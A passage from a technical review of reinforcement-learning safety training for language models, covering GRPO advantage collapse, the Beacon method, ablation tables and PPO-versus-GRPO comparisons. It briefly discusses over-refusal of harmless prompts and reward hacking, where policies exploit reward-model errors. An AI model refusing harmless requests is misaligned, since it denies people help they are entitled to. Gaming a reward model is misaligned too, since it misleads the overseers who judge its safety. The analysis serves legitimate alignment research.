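At $p=0.01$, the policy must sample 69 responses to have an even chance of producing at least one safe one. Larger groups therefore help with moderately hard prompts, but using them for the hardest prompts takes a lot of compute.

The formula doesn't give $p$ for real prompts. Chen and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model more consistent, which pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1. If they are right, the effect is large. Suppose a model responds safely half the time overall. If $p$ is 0.5 for every prompt, 99% of groups of eight are mixed. If $p$ is 0.99 for half the prompts and 0.01 for the rest, only 8% are. Collapse does no harm on the safe half, since the model already refuses those prompts, but on the other half it leaves the model with little signal to correct its unsafe responses.

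In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with plain GRPO on harmful prompts, using a binary safety reward. Half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. If the probability $p$ of a safe response were the same for every prompt, it would have to be about 8% to produce that result. A mixture of prompts that usually get safe responses and prompts that almost never do could also produce it.

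It is not unusual for about half of GRPO's groups to provide no training signal. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that when a model gave 16 answers to each question in a set with checkable answers, nearly 45% of these groups were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. A group that is entirely wrong provides no signal because all its answers get the same reward. GRPO became a standard method for training reasoning anyway, so a high rate of such groups doesn't by itself show that it will fail at safety training.

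The theorem also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what the model learns from other prompts. That learning matters because a model rarely sees the same prompt many times. Chen and colleagues trained for 4,500 steps with nine prompts per step, or 40,500 groups. Their data came from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which uses the prompts of a 40,000-example dataset, so the model probably saw each prompt about once. A prompt with $p=0.01$ would then have only an 8% chance of ever contributing a safe example. But if training on easier prompts first raised its $p$ to 0.1, the chance would be 57%. Whether collapse is lasting or temporary therefore depends mostly on how well refusals generalise, which the formula doesn't include.

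### What an entropy bonus does without a safety signal

Once a group has collapsed, only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus still act in the version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues analyse. The bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses, so the remaining objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{reg}}(\theta)=-\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda_H\,\mathcal H(\pi_\theta).$$

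Their second theorem asks which policy maximises this objective over a set $\mathcal U$ of responses that are all unsafe and all score the same. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, makes $\log\pi$ equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal U}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

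If both weights are positive, $\alpha$ is below 1 and the distribution is flatter than the reference. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0, so $\alpha=0.5$ and the formula takes square roots. If the reference model gives one harmful answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the flattened policy gives them 75% and 25% of the time. The model is as unsafe as before, but its harmful answers vary more, which Chen and colleagues call unsafe diversification.

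The theorem's result requires an entropy bonus. Without one, $\lambda_H=0$ and $\alpha=1$, so the best policy is the reference model, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back to that starting point. DeepSeekMath's GRPO objective had no entropy bonus, but adding one is common. Developers can avoid the risk of unsafe diversification that the theorem describes by leaving the bonus out.

The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal U$ contains no refusals. Flattening raises the probability of every rare response, and refusals are rare on hard prompts. With one harmful answer at 99%, one refusal at 1% and $\alpha=0.5$, the flattened policy would refuse 9% of the time, and more groups would be mixed. A real model can word harmful answers and refusals in many ways, and each rare wording gains probability, so the total probability of refusing could rise or fall. Chen and colleagues say that entropy does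 not inherently favor unsafe responses, but their argument depends on the claim that training cannot reach the safe ones.

The preliminary runs fit their prediction. On difficult harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while the responses' semantic entropy, a measure of how widely they spread over different meanings, rose throughout training. However, Chen and colleagues report no matching run without the entropy bonus, so the bonus may not be the cause. On mathematics tasks, *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy's entropy fell continuously under GRPO, using a stated objective with a KL penalty but no entropy bonus. This is consistent with the theorem's condition, although it concerns entropy over tokens rather than meanings.

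### Binary labels and continuous scores

Both theorems concern responses with identical rewards, and the preliminary findings about unsafe groups and rising entropy come from runs with binary rewards. In the main experiments, however, Chen and colleagues scored responses with ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that gives continuous scores for safety, utility and honesty. Beacon's results depend on those scores. The paper doesn't specify the reward for the plain GRPO baseline, so it is unclear whether Beacon and the baseline used the same one.

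With continuous scores, exact ties are rare, so an all-unsafe group usually has nonzero advantages and the signal does not vanish as the theorem describes. The risk is instead that GRPO magnifies noise in the scores, which *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) calls low-variance amplification. Amplifying small differences can also help if the reward model scores vague harmful answers above detailed ones, because GRPO will then favour vagueness, which could be a step towards refusing.

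Chen and colleagues tracked all-unsafe groups during training on Qwen3-8B and counted a group as collapsed if none of its advantages exceeded 0.05 in size. Groups whose continuous scores differ only slightly would almost never meet this definition. Standardised advantages have an average square of about 1, so at least one advantage in any ordinary group has a size of about 1 or more. They can all fall below 0.05 only if the scores are so close that the tiny constant in the denominator outweighs their standard deviation. This would happen if the scores were binary and identical, or if all eight responses were badly formatted, since Beacon's reward gives every such response a zero. The share of groups that were entirely unsafe, collapsed or not, is more informative, and Beacon had the lowest share on that measure too.

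### Results on four models

For Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with plain GRPO, DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and ThinkSafe, a supervised method that trains a model on its own filtered refusals. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the safety columns, and higher is better for the reasoning average, which covers four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest | Safety average | Reasoning average |
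|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 | 76.08 |
| DPO | 31.89 | 2.88 | 34.90 | 2.00 | 17.92 | 78.93 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 | 15.52 | 78.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.24 | 1.89 | 23.24 | 1.60 | 12.49 | 78.70 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 4.50 | 78.42 |
| Beacon | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.88 | 80.64 |

Plain GRPO removed only about a fifth of the average error, while ThinkSafe removed more than three quarters without reinforcement learning. At least some of the figures in the row for SFT followed by GRPO are probably mistakes. The row gives identical rates for HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and its StrongREJECT rate doesn't match a whole number of harmful responses to the 313 prompts (six would be 1.92%).

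GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate from 38.21% to 32.56% on HarmBench and from 43.00% to 34.45% on WildJailbreak, but raised it from 8.31% to 31.95% on StrongREJECT. The average error rose from 22.58% to 24.94%, but would have fallen to 19.03% if the StrongREJECT rate hadn't changed. A flaw in the reward model or an error in the table might explain the nearly fourfold increase on StrongREJECT. Advantage collapse doesn't explain it, though it could explain why a model fails to improve. StrongREJECT rates fell for the other three models, and the paper doesn't discuss the exception.

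GRPO did much better on the two distilled DeepSeek models. Average error fell from 43.73% to 24.69% on the 7B model and from 39.10% to 16.12% on the 8B model, both lower than ThinkSafe's 29.46% and 19.09%. Before training, these models gave harmful answers to about half or more of the harmful prompts. Mixed groups may therefore have been common, which would fit the theorem, although $p$ for individual prompts can't be determined from an average. GRPO also raised the 8B model's over-refusal from 0.40% to 25.60% and lowered its reasoning average from 67.68% to 63.33%.

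Beacon had the best safety average on all four models, with 1.69% on Qwen3-4B, 16.26% on the 7B DeepSeek model and 6.27% on the 8B one. Plain GRPO did better on HarmBench with the 8B DeepSeek model, answering 18.77% of prompts harmfully, compared with 20.93% for Beacon. Chen and colleagues also ran four automated jailbreak methods on 300 HarmBench behaviours. The attacks succeeded 1.33% of the time on average against Beacon, 6.58% against ThinkSafe and 11.75% against GRPO. Beacon also kept its lead on Qwen3-8B when GPT-6 or human annotators judged the responses.

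Chen and colleagues probably copied their baseline figures for the untrained models and the supervised methods from Lee and colleagues, since the two sets match almost digit for digit and fresh random samples would be very unlikely to reproduce them. This makes the comparison with ThinkSafe fairer in one respect, because ThinkSafe's own developers had good reason to tune it well. Chen and colleagues ran the reinforcement-learning baselines themselves, and they had less reason to tune these because they were comparing them with their own method, which won.

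In their base GRPO objective, Chen and colleagues used a KL weight of 1.0, which is 25 times the weight in DeepSeekMath and keeps the policy much closer to its starting point. A lighter penalty might have made plain GRPO perform better, though one outside result suggests the difference would not be dramatic. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B by GRPO with a KL weight of 0.04, a continuous safety score and no entropy bonus, and average error fell from 48.22% to 37.0%, a reduction of just under a quarter. Like Chen and colleagues, they were comparing GRPO with their own method.

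### Beacon's four components

Chen and colleagues built Beacon from two changes meant to strengthen the safety signal and two meant to limit over-refusal.

Trajectory filtering sorts the responses in a group by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps in advantage. In a group of eight, it keeps three of the four pairs, so the update ignores the two responses in the middle. If all eight scores are equal, every gap is zero and filtering adds nothing.

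Safe reference supervision adds a supervised term to the objective for harmful prompts, which raises the probability of a safe example response $y^*$ of length $T$:

$$J_{\mathrm{SRS}}(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t}).$$

The examples come from ThinkSafe's dataset and include both the reasoning and the answer. Training on them amounts to running SFT alongside GRPO. The paper introduces this as a remedy for groups whose signal has vanished, but the published algorithm applies it to every harmful prompt.

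Beacon's category-aware reward is the safety score alone for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores. Badly formatted responses get zero in either category. Suppose a needless refusal of a harmless prompt scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.8 on all three. A reward based on safety alone would be higher for the refusal, but Beacon's reward is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.8 for the answer.

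The last component is a second KL penalty, applied only to harmless prompts, which keeps the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. Chen and colleagues present it as a way to protect harmless requests without restricting safety updates, but the base objective's KL penalty still applies to every prompt, including harmful ones.

To measure what each component contributes, they trained Qwen3-8B with different combinations. "Safe rollouts" is the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts.

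| Components | Safety error | XSTest over-refusal | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.16 | 10.20 | 24.34 |
| Filtering and safe references | 2.36 | 14.40 | 49.74 |
| All except filtering | 5.42 | 1.40 | 50.46 |
| All except safe references | 4.68 | 1.60 | 50.38 |
| All except category-aware rewards | 2.04 | 7.80 | 50.32 |
| All except the extra KL penalty | 2.25 | 6.60 | 50.34 |
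| Full Beacon | 1.88 | 1.20 | 50.64 |

Adding safe references to filtering made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Adding both of the components for harmless prompts nearly eliminated this over-refusal, but with only one of them, it stayed between 6.60% and 7.80%.

The safety column is harder to reconcile with the theory. Removing filtering raised the error by 3.54 points, while removing safe references raised it by 2.80. According to the theory, safe references should matter most, because only they show the model a safe response when the whole group is unsafe. The error was also 5.16% with filtering alone and 15.52% with plain GRPO, although filtering only drops some responses from the update. Either filtering solves a problem unrelated to collapse, or the filtering-only and plain GRPO runs differed in some other way, such as the reward.

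This column also contains an error. If it averages the same four benchmarks as before, the over-refusal rate of 14.40% alone contributes 3.60 points, so the average can't be 2.36%. If it averages only the three harmful-response rates, full Beacon should score 2.10%, not 1.88%. The "safe rollouts" column is puzzling too, because adding either safe references or the two components for harmless prompts to filtering doubled the figure. The ablation supports using all the components together, but it is weak evidence about which ones are responsible for the improvement.

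### Whether PPO's critic avoids the problem

Unlike GRPO, PPO still pushes down harmful answers when every response is unsafe, but this push is weak if refusals are rare and the critic is accurate. Suppose the policy refuses a type of prompt 1% of the time, so that about ten of 1,000 responses are safe. With GRPO groups of eight, those ten refusals will usually be spread over nine or ten mixed groups, where a lone refusal gets a large positive advantage. GRPO therefore uses nearly every refusal and loses only the push away from harmful answers in the groups where every response is unsafe. In PPO, an accurate critic would predict a reward of about 0.01 for these prompts, so that push would be an advantage of only about −0.01 per harmful answer.

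A critic could also help by applying what it has learned from other prompts. Suppose a model reasons partway through a response that the request may be illegal, then complies anyway. If such reasoning has led to refusals on other prompts, the critic may raise its prediction from 0.1 to 0.3 at that point. With $\lambda=0$, the tokens that caused the rise receive a total advantage of 0.2, even though the response as a whole was harmful. GRPO cannot credit part of a response this way. But the benefit disappears at $\lambda=1$, which was the best setting in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests.

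Chen and colleagues did not test PPO, and few studies compare it directly with GRPO on a safety task. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both algorithms and measured how often the model solved a problem within $k$ attempts, for values of $k$ up to 256. If a critic made up for the signal GRPO loses when every answer in a group is wrong, PPO should have gained most on AIME 2025, the hardest test set. But PPO's overall score there was 27.17, compared with 28.33 for GRPO, while PPO was ahead on the two easier sets, by 83.24 to 81.04 and by 90.09 to 88.65. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the algorithms differed by two problems at 256 attempts, so the result doesn't show that PPO is worse on hard problems, but it also gives no sign that a critic helps with them.

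### Why general remedies did not help

Chen and colleagues also tried three existing modifications of GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Average safety error was 16.09% with NGRPO, 16.10% with GDPO and 16.54% with MDP-GRPO, compared with 15.52% for plain GRPO. These gaps of about a point or less are too small to show that the modifications did harm, but none reduced the error. They conclude that general fixes for advantage collapse are not enough for safety. They didn't test why, but the design of each method suggests reasons.

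NGRPO adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation. If eight responses all score 0 and the maximum is 1, the mean becomes $1/9$ and each response gets an advantage of about −0.35. The method needs a known maximum reward, which a mathematics checker has but a learned reward model may not. It also lowers the advantage of rare successes. For a group with one correct response in eight, Nan and colleagues calculate that the success's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, while each failure's goes from −0.35 to −0.50. In refusal training, this would weaken the reinforcement of rare refusals, which the model most needs to repeat.

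The imaginary response also contains no text for the model to learn from. NGRPO makes the sampled harmful answers less likely and relies on exploration to find something better. This can work in mathematics, where NGRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 28.33 to 31.28. On a harmful prompt, much of the lost probability may go to other harmful answers. Nan and colleagues say NGRPO raises the policy's entropy. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalising wrong answers sometimes barely raised the probability of correct ones, or even lowered it.

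MDP-GRPO, from Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, samples at several temperatures, for example 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, in an attempt to prevent identical groups. Low temperatures favour the model's most probable response, and high ones produce more variety. If the most probable response to a prompt is harmful, nearly all the low-temperature samples will be harmful, so they add little.

The method compares each score with a fixed midpoint of 0.5 as well as with the group mean, so a group of zeros gets negative advantages. The midpoint suits the tasks the method was built for, in which a program checks what fraction of a prompt's formatting and wording rules the response satisfies, but a reward model's safety scores may not centre on 0.5. An optional part of the method applies a stronger KL penalty to responses with negative advantages. On a prompt that the model always answers harmfully, this penalty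 would tie the policy more closely to a reference model that also complies.

*GDPO* (2026) addresses a different problem, which arises when training uses several rewards. GRPO adds the rewards before standardising them, so different combinations can produce the same advantages. Suppose a group has two responses, and the first beats the second by one point on safety but ties on utility. The advantages are +1 and −1, and they would be the same if the first response won by one point on both rewards. GDPO instead standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Under the formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the second case then gives +2 and −2, before a final rescaling across the batch.

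This doesn't help a group whose safety scores are all equal, because the safety part of the advantage is still zero. It could even make matters worse if the rewards for a harmful prompt include utility, because differences in utility would then determine the whole advantage, and training would favour the most useful harmful answer.

Chen and colleagues cite several other remedies that they did not test. One is AVSPO, proposed in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which changes the reward statistics used to compute advantages, as NGRPO does. Another, Scaf-GRPO, adds hints to the prompt when a model keeps failing. Hints seem well suited to refusals, because many models can refuse a request when told to. When Qwen3-8B was instructed to refuse, over 99% of its responses to harmful prompts passed Lee and colleagues' safety filter. Sampling part of each group with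 such an instruction would make mixed groups common, even where the model almost never refuses without it.

Supplying safe responses therefore looks more promising than recalculating the advantages of harmful ones, and ThinkSafe's low error on the Qwen models supports this. The main evidence against it is Beacon's ablation, in which the remaining three components still reduced the error to 4.68% without safe references, close to ThinkSafe's 4.50%.

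## Head-to-head experiments between PPO and GRPO

Few studies have run both PPO and GRPO on the same safety task, and their results conflict. In one, the best PPO and GRPO runs reach similar safety scores, as one might expect, since in theory PPO's critic adds little on prompts that a model almost always answers harmfully. In another, GRPO removes most of the measured harm while PPO removes hardly any. Some of these comparisons are fairer to both algorithms than others, which may explain much of the conflict.

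### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both algorithms should start from the same model, because earlier training affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, then trained them with PPO. One model's mixture included four copies of a particular dataset, and another's included eight. Both models began with a similar mix of answer formats, but PPO pushed them towards different formats, and the eight-copy model finished with lower accuracy. If a study trained one of these models with PPO and the other with GRPO, an effect of pretraining would look like an effect of the algorithm.

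A fair comparison also requires PPO and GRPO to use the same reward, including any rules about format or length, and the same number of sampled responses. The number of responses is easy to overlook because GRPO draws several per prompt.

A policy that moves further from the reference model can usually get more reward, so a fair test compares PPO and GRPO scores at equal KL divergence. Using the same KL coefficient doesn't guarantee equal divergence, because the two methods apply the penalty at different points and it can restrain them by different amounts.

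PPO has more settings to get wrong than GRPO, including those of its critic, so a fair comparison gives each algorithm a similar number of tuning trials over a range of settings that suits it. Each algorithm also needs several training runs because reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed. Even if a significance test across evaluation prompts shows that two trained models differ, the same gap might not appear if the researchers trained both again.

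### The best reward possible at each KL distance

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They calculated the most reward any method could gain at a given KL distance from the starting model, then checked how close PPO and GRPO came.

Their calculation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, which they call the tilted policy. Taking logarithms gives

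$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{R(y,x)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

Averaging both sides over the tilted policy's responses gives one KL divergence, and averaging over the reference model's responses gives minus the KL divergence in the other direction. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the reward gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]=\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

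In the earlier example, where a refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer 0, the tilted policy at $\beta=0.5$ raises refusals from 25% to 71%, a reward gain of 0.46 at a KL divergence of 0.47. No policy with the same or smaller KL divergence can gain more. A policy that also refuses 71% of the time, but words its refusals differently from the reference model, would have the same gain and a larger KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\beta$ traces a curve called the reward–KL frontier. A policy falls below this curve when it has changed in ways that don't earn reward.

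The team estimated the frontier without any training. They sampled 10,000 responses to each prompt from the starting model, weighted each response by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and subtracted the unweighted average score from the weighted average.

They also tested best-of-$N$ sampling, with $N$ up to 10,000. This method draws $N$ responses from the untrained model and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but every answer takes more compute because the developer has to generate and score $N$ responses.

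### PPO and GRPO on BeaverTails

The team started with Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on conversations, and took prompts from BeaverTails. For the reward model, they trained another Zephyr-7B on safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. They ran each algorithm 13 times with different settings and recorded the largest reward gain each run reached within the frontier's KL range, from 0 to 9.14. The medians below are calculated from their list of runs.

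| Method | Lowest gain | Median gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 13 runs | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 |
| GRPO, 13 runs | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 |
| Best-of-N | – | – | 2.722 |
| Estimated limit | – | – | 2.764 |

The best GRPO run reached 77% of the estimated limit, the best PPO run 75%, and best-of-N 98%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that, at every KL distance tested, PPO and GRPO stayed well below the frontier while best-of-N stayed on or near it.

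The close match between best-of-N and the estimated limit is less impressive at the high-KL end of the curve. With 10,000 samples, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed $\ln(10{,}000)\approx9.21$, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. At a KL divergence of 9.14, the estimated limit is therefore close to the score of the best response in 10,000, which is also the response best-of-N returns. The true limit there could be higher, in which case PPO and GRPO would be even further below it.

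The team sees the shortfall as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out ordinary training difficulties. Best-of-N chooses a response separately for each prompt, while PPO and GRPO have to find one set of parameters that works for all prompts. Noisy updates also move the policy in directions that don't increase the reward, and larger batches might have reduced this.

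The best PPO and GRPO runs are effectively tied. Their gains differ by 0.033, while two GRPO runs in the list with identical settings (a KL coefficient of 0.01, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, a batch size of 256 and groups of 16) had gains of 2.104 and 1.909, a difference about six times as large.

GRPO was more reliable across the sweep, and its worst run beat 10 of the 13 PPO runs. PPO's best run made one pass over each batch of responses, while a run with the same listed settings but two passes gained only 1.698. But the sweep tested PPO over a wider range of KL coefficients (0.001 to 0.05, compared with 0.003 to 0.02 for GRPO), and a wider range usually includes more bad settings. GRPO also used batches of 256, eight times the size of PPO's, which should have made its updates less noisy. GRPO may be easier to tune for this task, but the larger batches could account for some or all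 of its advantage.

By the criteria above, this is still the best safety comparison. It used the same starting model and reward for both algorithms, gave each 13 attempts, and accounted for KL distance in the frontier. But the batch sizes differed, and the sweep did not repeat each setting with several seeds.

### Why reward gain is not a harmful-response rate

A reward gain of 2.1 is a difference in the reward model's score and does not correspond to a fixed reduction in harm. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 2.117 points above another should win about 89% of comparisons, and one that scores 2.722 points above should win about 94%. The gap between GRPO and best-of-N looks smaller in these percentages than in the table, but they only measure which of two responses is safer, and the safer response can still be harmful.

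Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 harmful prompts. If training improves the wording of the 90 refusals, raising their scores by 2.35 points each, and leaves the harmful answers unchanged, the average score rises by about 2.1 points and the harmful-response rate stays at 10%. If training instead replaces the 10 harmful answers with refusals that score 5 points higher, the average rises by only 0.5 points, but the harmful-response rate falls to zero.

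The team also used the same reward model to train the policies and to measure them, so any reward hacking would look like improvement. Under their own theory, if the reward model overrates a harmful response by 0.2 points, tilting multiplies that response's relative weight by an extra factor of 1.5 at $\beta=0.5$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.1$. The policy therefore exploits the error more when the KL penalty is lighter. Best-of-N has the same weakness, because the highest-scoring response out of 10,000 may be the one that the reward model overrates most. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the damage, but their proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all the models share.

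One of their examples applies directly to refusals. Suppose annotators only compare refusals with other refusals and helpful answers with other helpful answers. A reward model could then add any constant to the score of every refusal without changing its training loss, because the constant cancels within each pair. It would rank responses correctly within each kind, but its scores would not reliably indicate whether the policy should refuse. A policy could therefore gain a lot of reward from such a model while refusing too often or too rarely.

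### A filter's confidence as the reward

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, found a much larger difference between PPO and GRPO. They studied a model whose responses pass through a filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which substitutes a refusal for any response it rates as unsafe. A filter makes most of its mistakes on borderline responses, so they trained the model to avoid giving such responses.

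The comparison of PPO and GRPO used the reward $|t-0.5|$, where $t$ is the filter's probability that the response is unsafe. A response with $t=0.05$ earns 0.45, and a borderline one with $t=0.5$ earns nothing. A blatantly harmful response with $t=0.95$ also earns 0.45, because the filter will catch it. The reward therefore doesn't favour refusing over giving a blatantly harmful response. Training still reduced harm, probably because the filter already rated most of the model's responses as safe and the easiest way to increase the reward was to make them safer.

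Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks, 880 plainly harmful questions and 3,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4.1 graded the output of the model and filter together. A filtered response received the best possible score for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

| Training | Harmfulness (0 to 3) | Helpfulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 2.72 |
| GRPO | 0.03 | 2.75 |
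| PPO | 0.16 | 2.68 |

GRPO cut the average harmfulness score by more than four fifths, and PPO cut it by about a sixth. Only GRPO's reduction was statistically significant, and neither algorithm changed helpfulness significantly. The score averages the severity of harm across responses, so it doesn't give the percentage of responses that were harmful. An average of 0.19 could mean that 19% of responses were slightly harmful or that about 6% were highly harmful.

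PPO used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, a batch size of eight per device with two accumulation steps, a KL coefficient of 0.05, a clip limit of 0.2 and a weight of 0.1 on the critic's loss. Training made one pass over the prompts, with responses limited to 96 tokens. The learning rate, batch size and response length were the same for GRPO. Using the same learning rate may favor one algorithm, since the best rate for one needn't suit the other. In the Apple team's sweep, every PPO run used a higher learning rate than any GRPO run.

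Ball and Haupt report no search over PPO settings, and they use PPO only in an appendix, to check a method they had built around GRPO. GRPO sampled eight responses per prompt, about 63,000 in total. If PPO sampled one per prompt, as is common, it learned from fewer than 8,000 and also had to train a critic on them. GRPO's listed settings include no KL coefficient, so the two policies may also have faced different limits on how far they could move from the reference model.

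PPO's scores barely changed, as one would expect from a run that hadn't learned much yet. The training rewards could show whether that was the reason. If PPO's reward rose as much as GRPO's without a similar drop in harm, the two algorithms learned different ways to satisfy the filter. If it hardly rose, the settings or the shortage of samples were probably the cause. With only one run of each algorithm, the result shows that PPO can fail with settings that work for GRPO, but it is little evidence of how a well-tuned PPO would do.

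The finding that GRPO left helpfulness unchanged also depends on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same GRPO-trained model, harmfulness fell significantly, by 0.39 points from 0.47, but so did helpfulness, by 0.24 points from 3.03. Even with GPT-4.1 as the judge, helpfulness fell by 0.18 points on plainly harmful prompts and rose slightly on ordinary ones. Some loss on harmful prompts is unavoidable, because a plain refusal gets the lowest score on the helpfulness scale.

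### Training a safety classifier

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a safety filter rather than the language model it protects. The filter, a classifier built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads a list of safety policies and a prompt or response. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and the category of any violation. The reward is a weighted sum of whether the verdict (0.55) and the category (0.45) match existing labels, multiplied by a score for correct formatting.

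On four test sets whose policies the classifier hadn't seen in training, it got 93.50% of the verdicts and 76.43% of the categories right when trained with PPO, and 92.84% and 79.70% when trained with GRPO. Li and colleagues call the two methods comparable and say GRPO offers a better balance. Most of PPO's lead on verdicts comes from one test set, OpenAI Moderation, where PPO scored 86.15% and GRPO 83.42%.

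The two runs probably didn't start from the same model, though. According to the text, the PPO run had no supervised warm-up (SFT before reinforcement learning), but the GRPO figures are identical to those elsewhere in the paper for GRPO with a warm-up on 1,383 worked examples. Without the warm-up, GRPO got 91.02% of verdicts and 56.11% of categories right. If the description of the PPO run is correct, PPO beat GRPO by 20 percentage points on categories when both started from the same model. If the PPO run did have a warm-up, the two methods were about equal. The paper doesn't give PPO's settings, so it's hard to judge how carefully the team tuned it.

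Even a clean comparison of PPO and GRPO on harm classification would be weak evidence about how they compare for refusals. A classifier only has to recognise harm, while a refusing model must also change its response, and many models can already do the first without reliably doing the second. The training signal is also easier to use in classification. A classifier choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" will often produce both verdicts in a group of samples, so GRPO's advantages are less likely to collapse to zero than on a prompt where a model complies 99 times in 100. And because the reward compares the verdict with a fixed label, a wrong answer gains nothing by being persuasive. A learned judge of refusals may well reward a persuasive wrong answer.

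### A comparison claimed but not run

A different group, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), claim in the abstract of *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* to compare GRPO with PPO and DPO, and to show that GRPO achieves alignment with significantly less computation. In the results section, however, they write that a full comparison was beyond their resources, and speculate that PPO would eventually reach a similar reward. The abstract is therefore not evidence that GRPO beats PPO on safety, because the experiment needed to show this didn't take place.

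The study compared GRPO only with the model before GRPO training, at three sizes of Qwen2.5. It used 7,000 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, 6,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A small reward model scored each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and GRPO maximised the average of these scores, using groups of four responses and no KL penalty. The safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 on the 0.5B model, from 0.62 to 0.82 on the 7B model and from 0.67 to 0.85 on the 14B model.

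The same reward model supplied the training signal and the test scores, so part of the rise could be reward hacking, especially without a KL penalty. A small human test gives some evidence that the responses did improve. Three annotators compared the 7B model's responses to 100 prompts before and after training, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%. The test prompts were all adversarial, so the results don't show whether the model started to refuse harmless requests.

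### Comparisons outside safety

Neither algorithm wins consistently on other tasks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with one billion parameters and 15 runs of each algorithm. The best GRPO run gained 0.282 and the best PPO run 0.214, against an estimated limit of 0.387. The gap of 0.068 is unlikely to be chance alone, since five GRPO runs with identical listed settings ranged only from 0.249 to 0.277. However, most PPO runs again used smaller batches. In the mathematics tests by Nan and colleagues, PPO led on two of three test sets. Zhao and colleagues controlled all of their models' pretraining data, then applied PPO, GRPO and repeated supervised training on a model's own correct answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Safety researchers could adapt this design by controlling how many refusals each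 model sees before reinforcement learning, since that affects how often either algorithm will sample one.

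## Comparisons with supervised and preference-based training

Developers can teach a model to refuse without reinforcement learning, by supervised fine-tuning on written refusals or by DPO on pairs of responses. Both are simpler to run than PPO or GRPO. The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning adds enough to justify the extra compute. REINFORCE++ beat supervised fine-tuning in one study and PPO roughly matched DPO in another, but GRPO did worse than methods that use less compute in two further studies.

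### What each method learns from

SFT and DPO learn from fixed examples. These can include refusals that the model would never sample by itself, but unlike the rollouts in PPO and GRPO, they don't expose the model's own mistakes.

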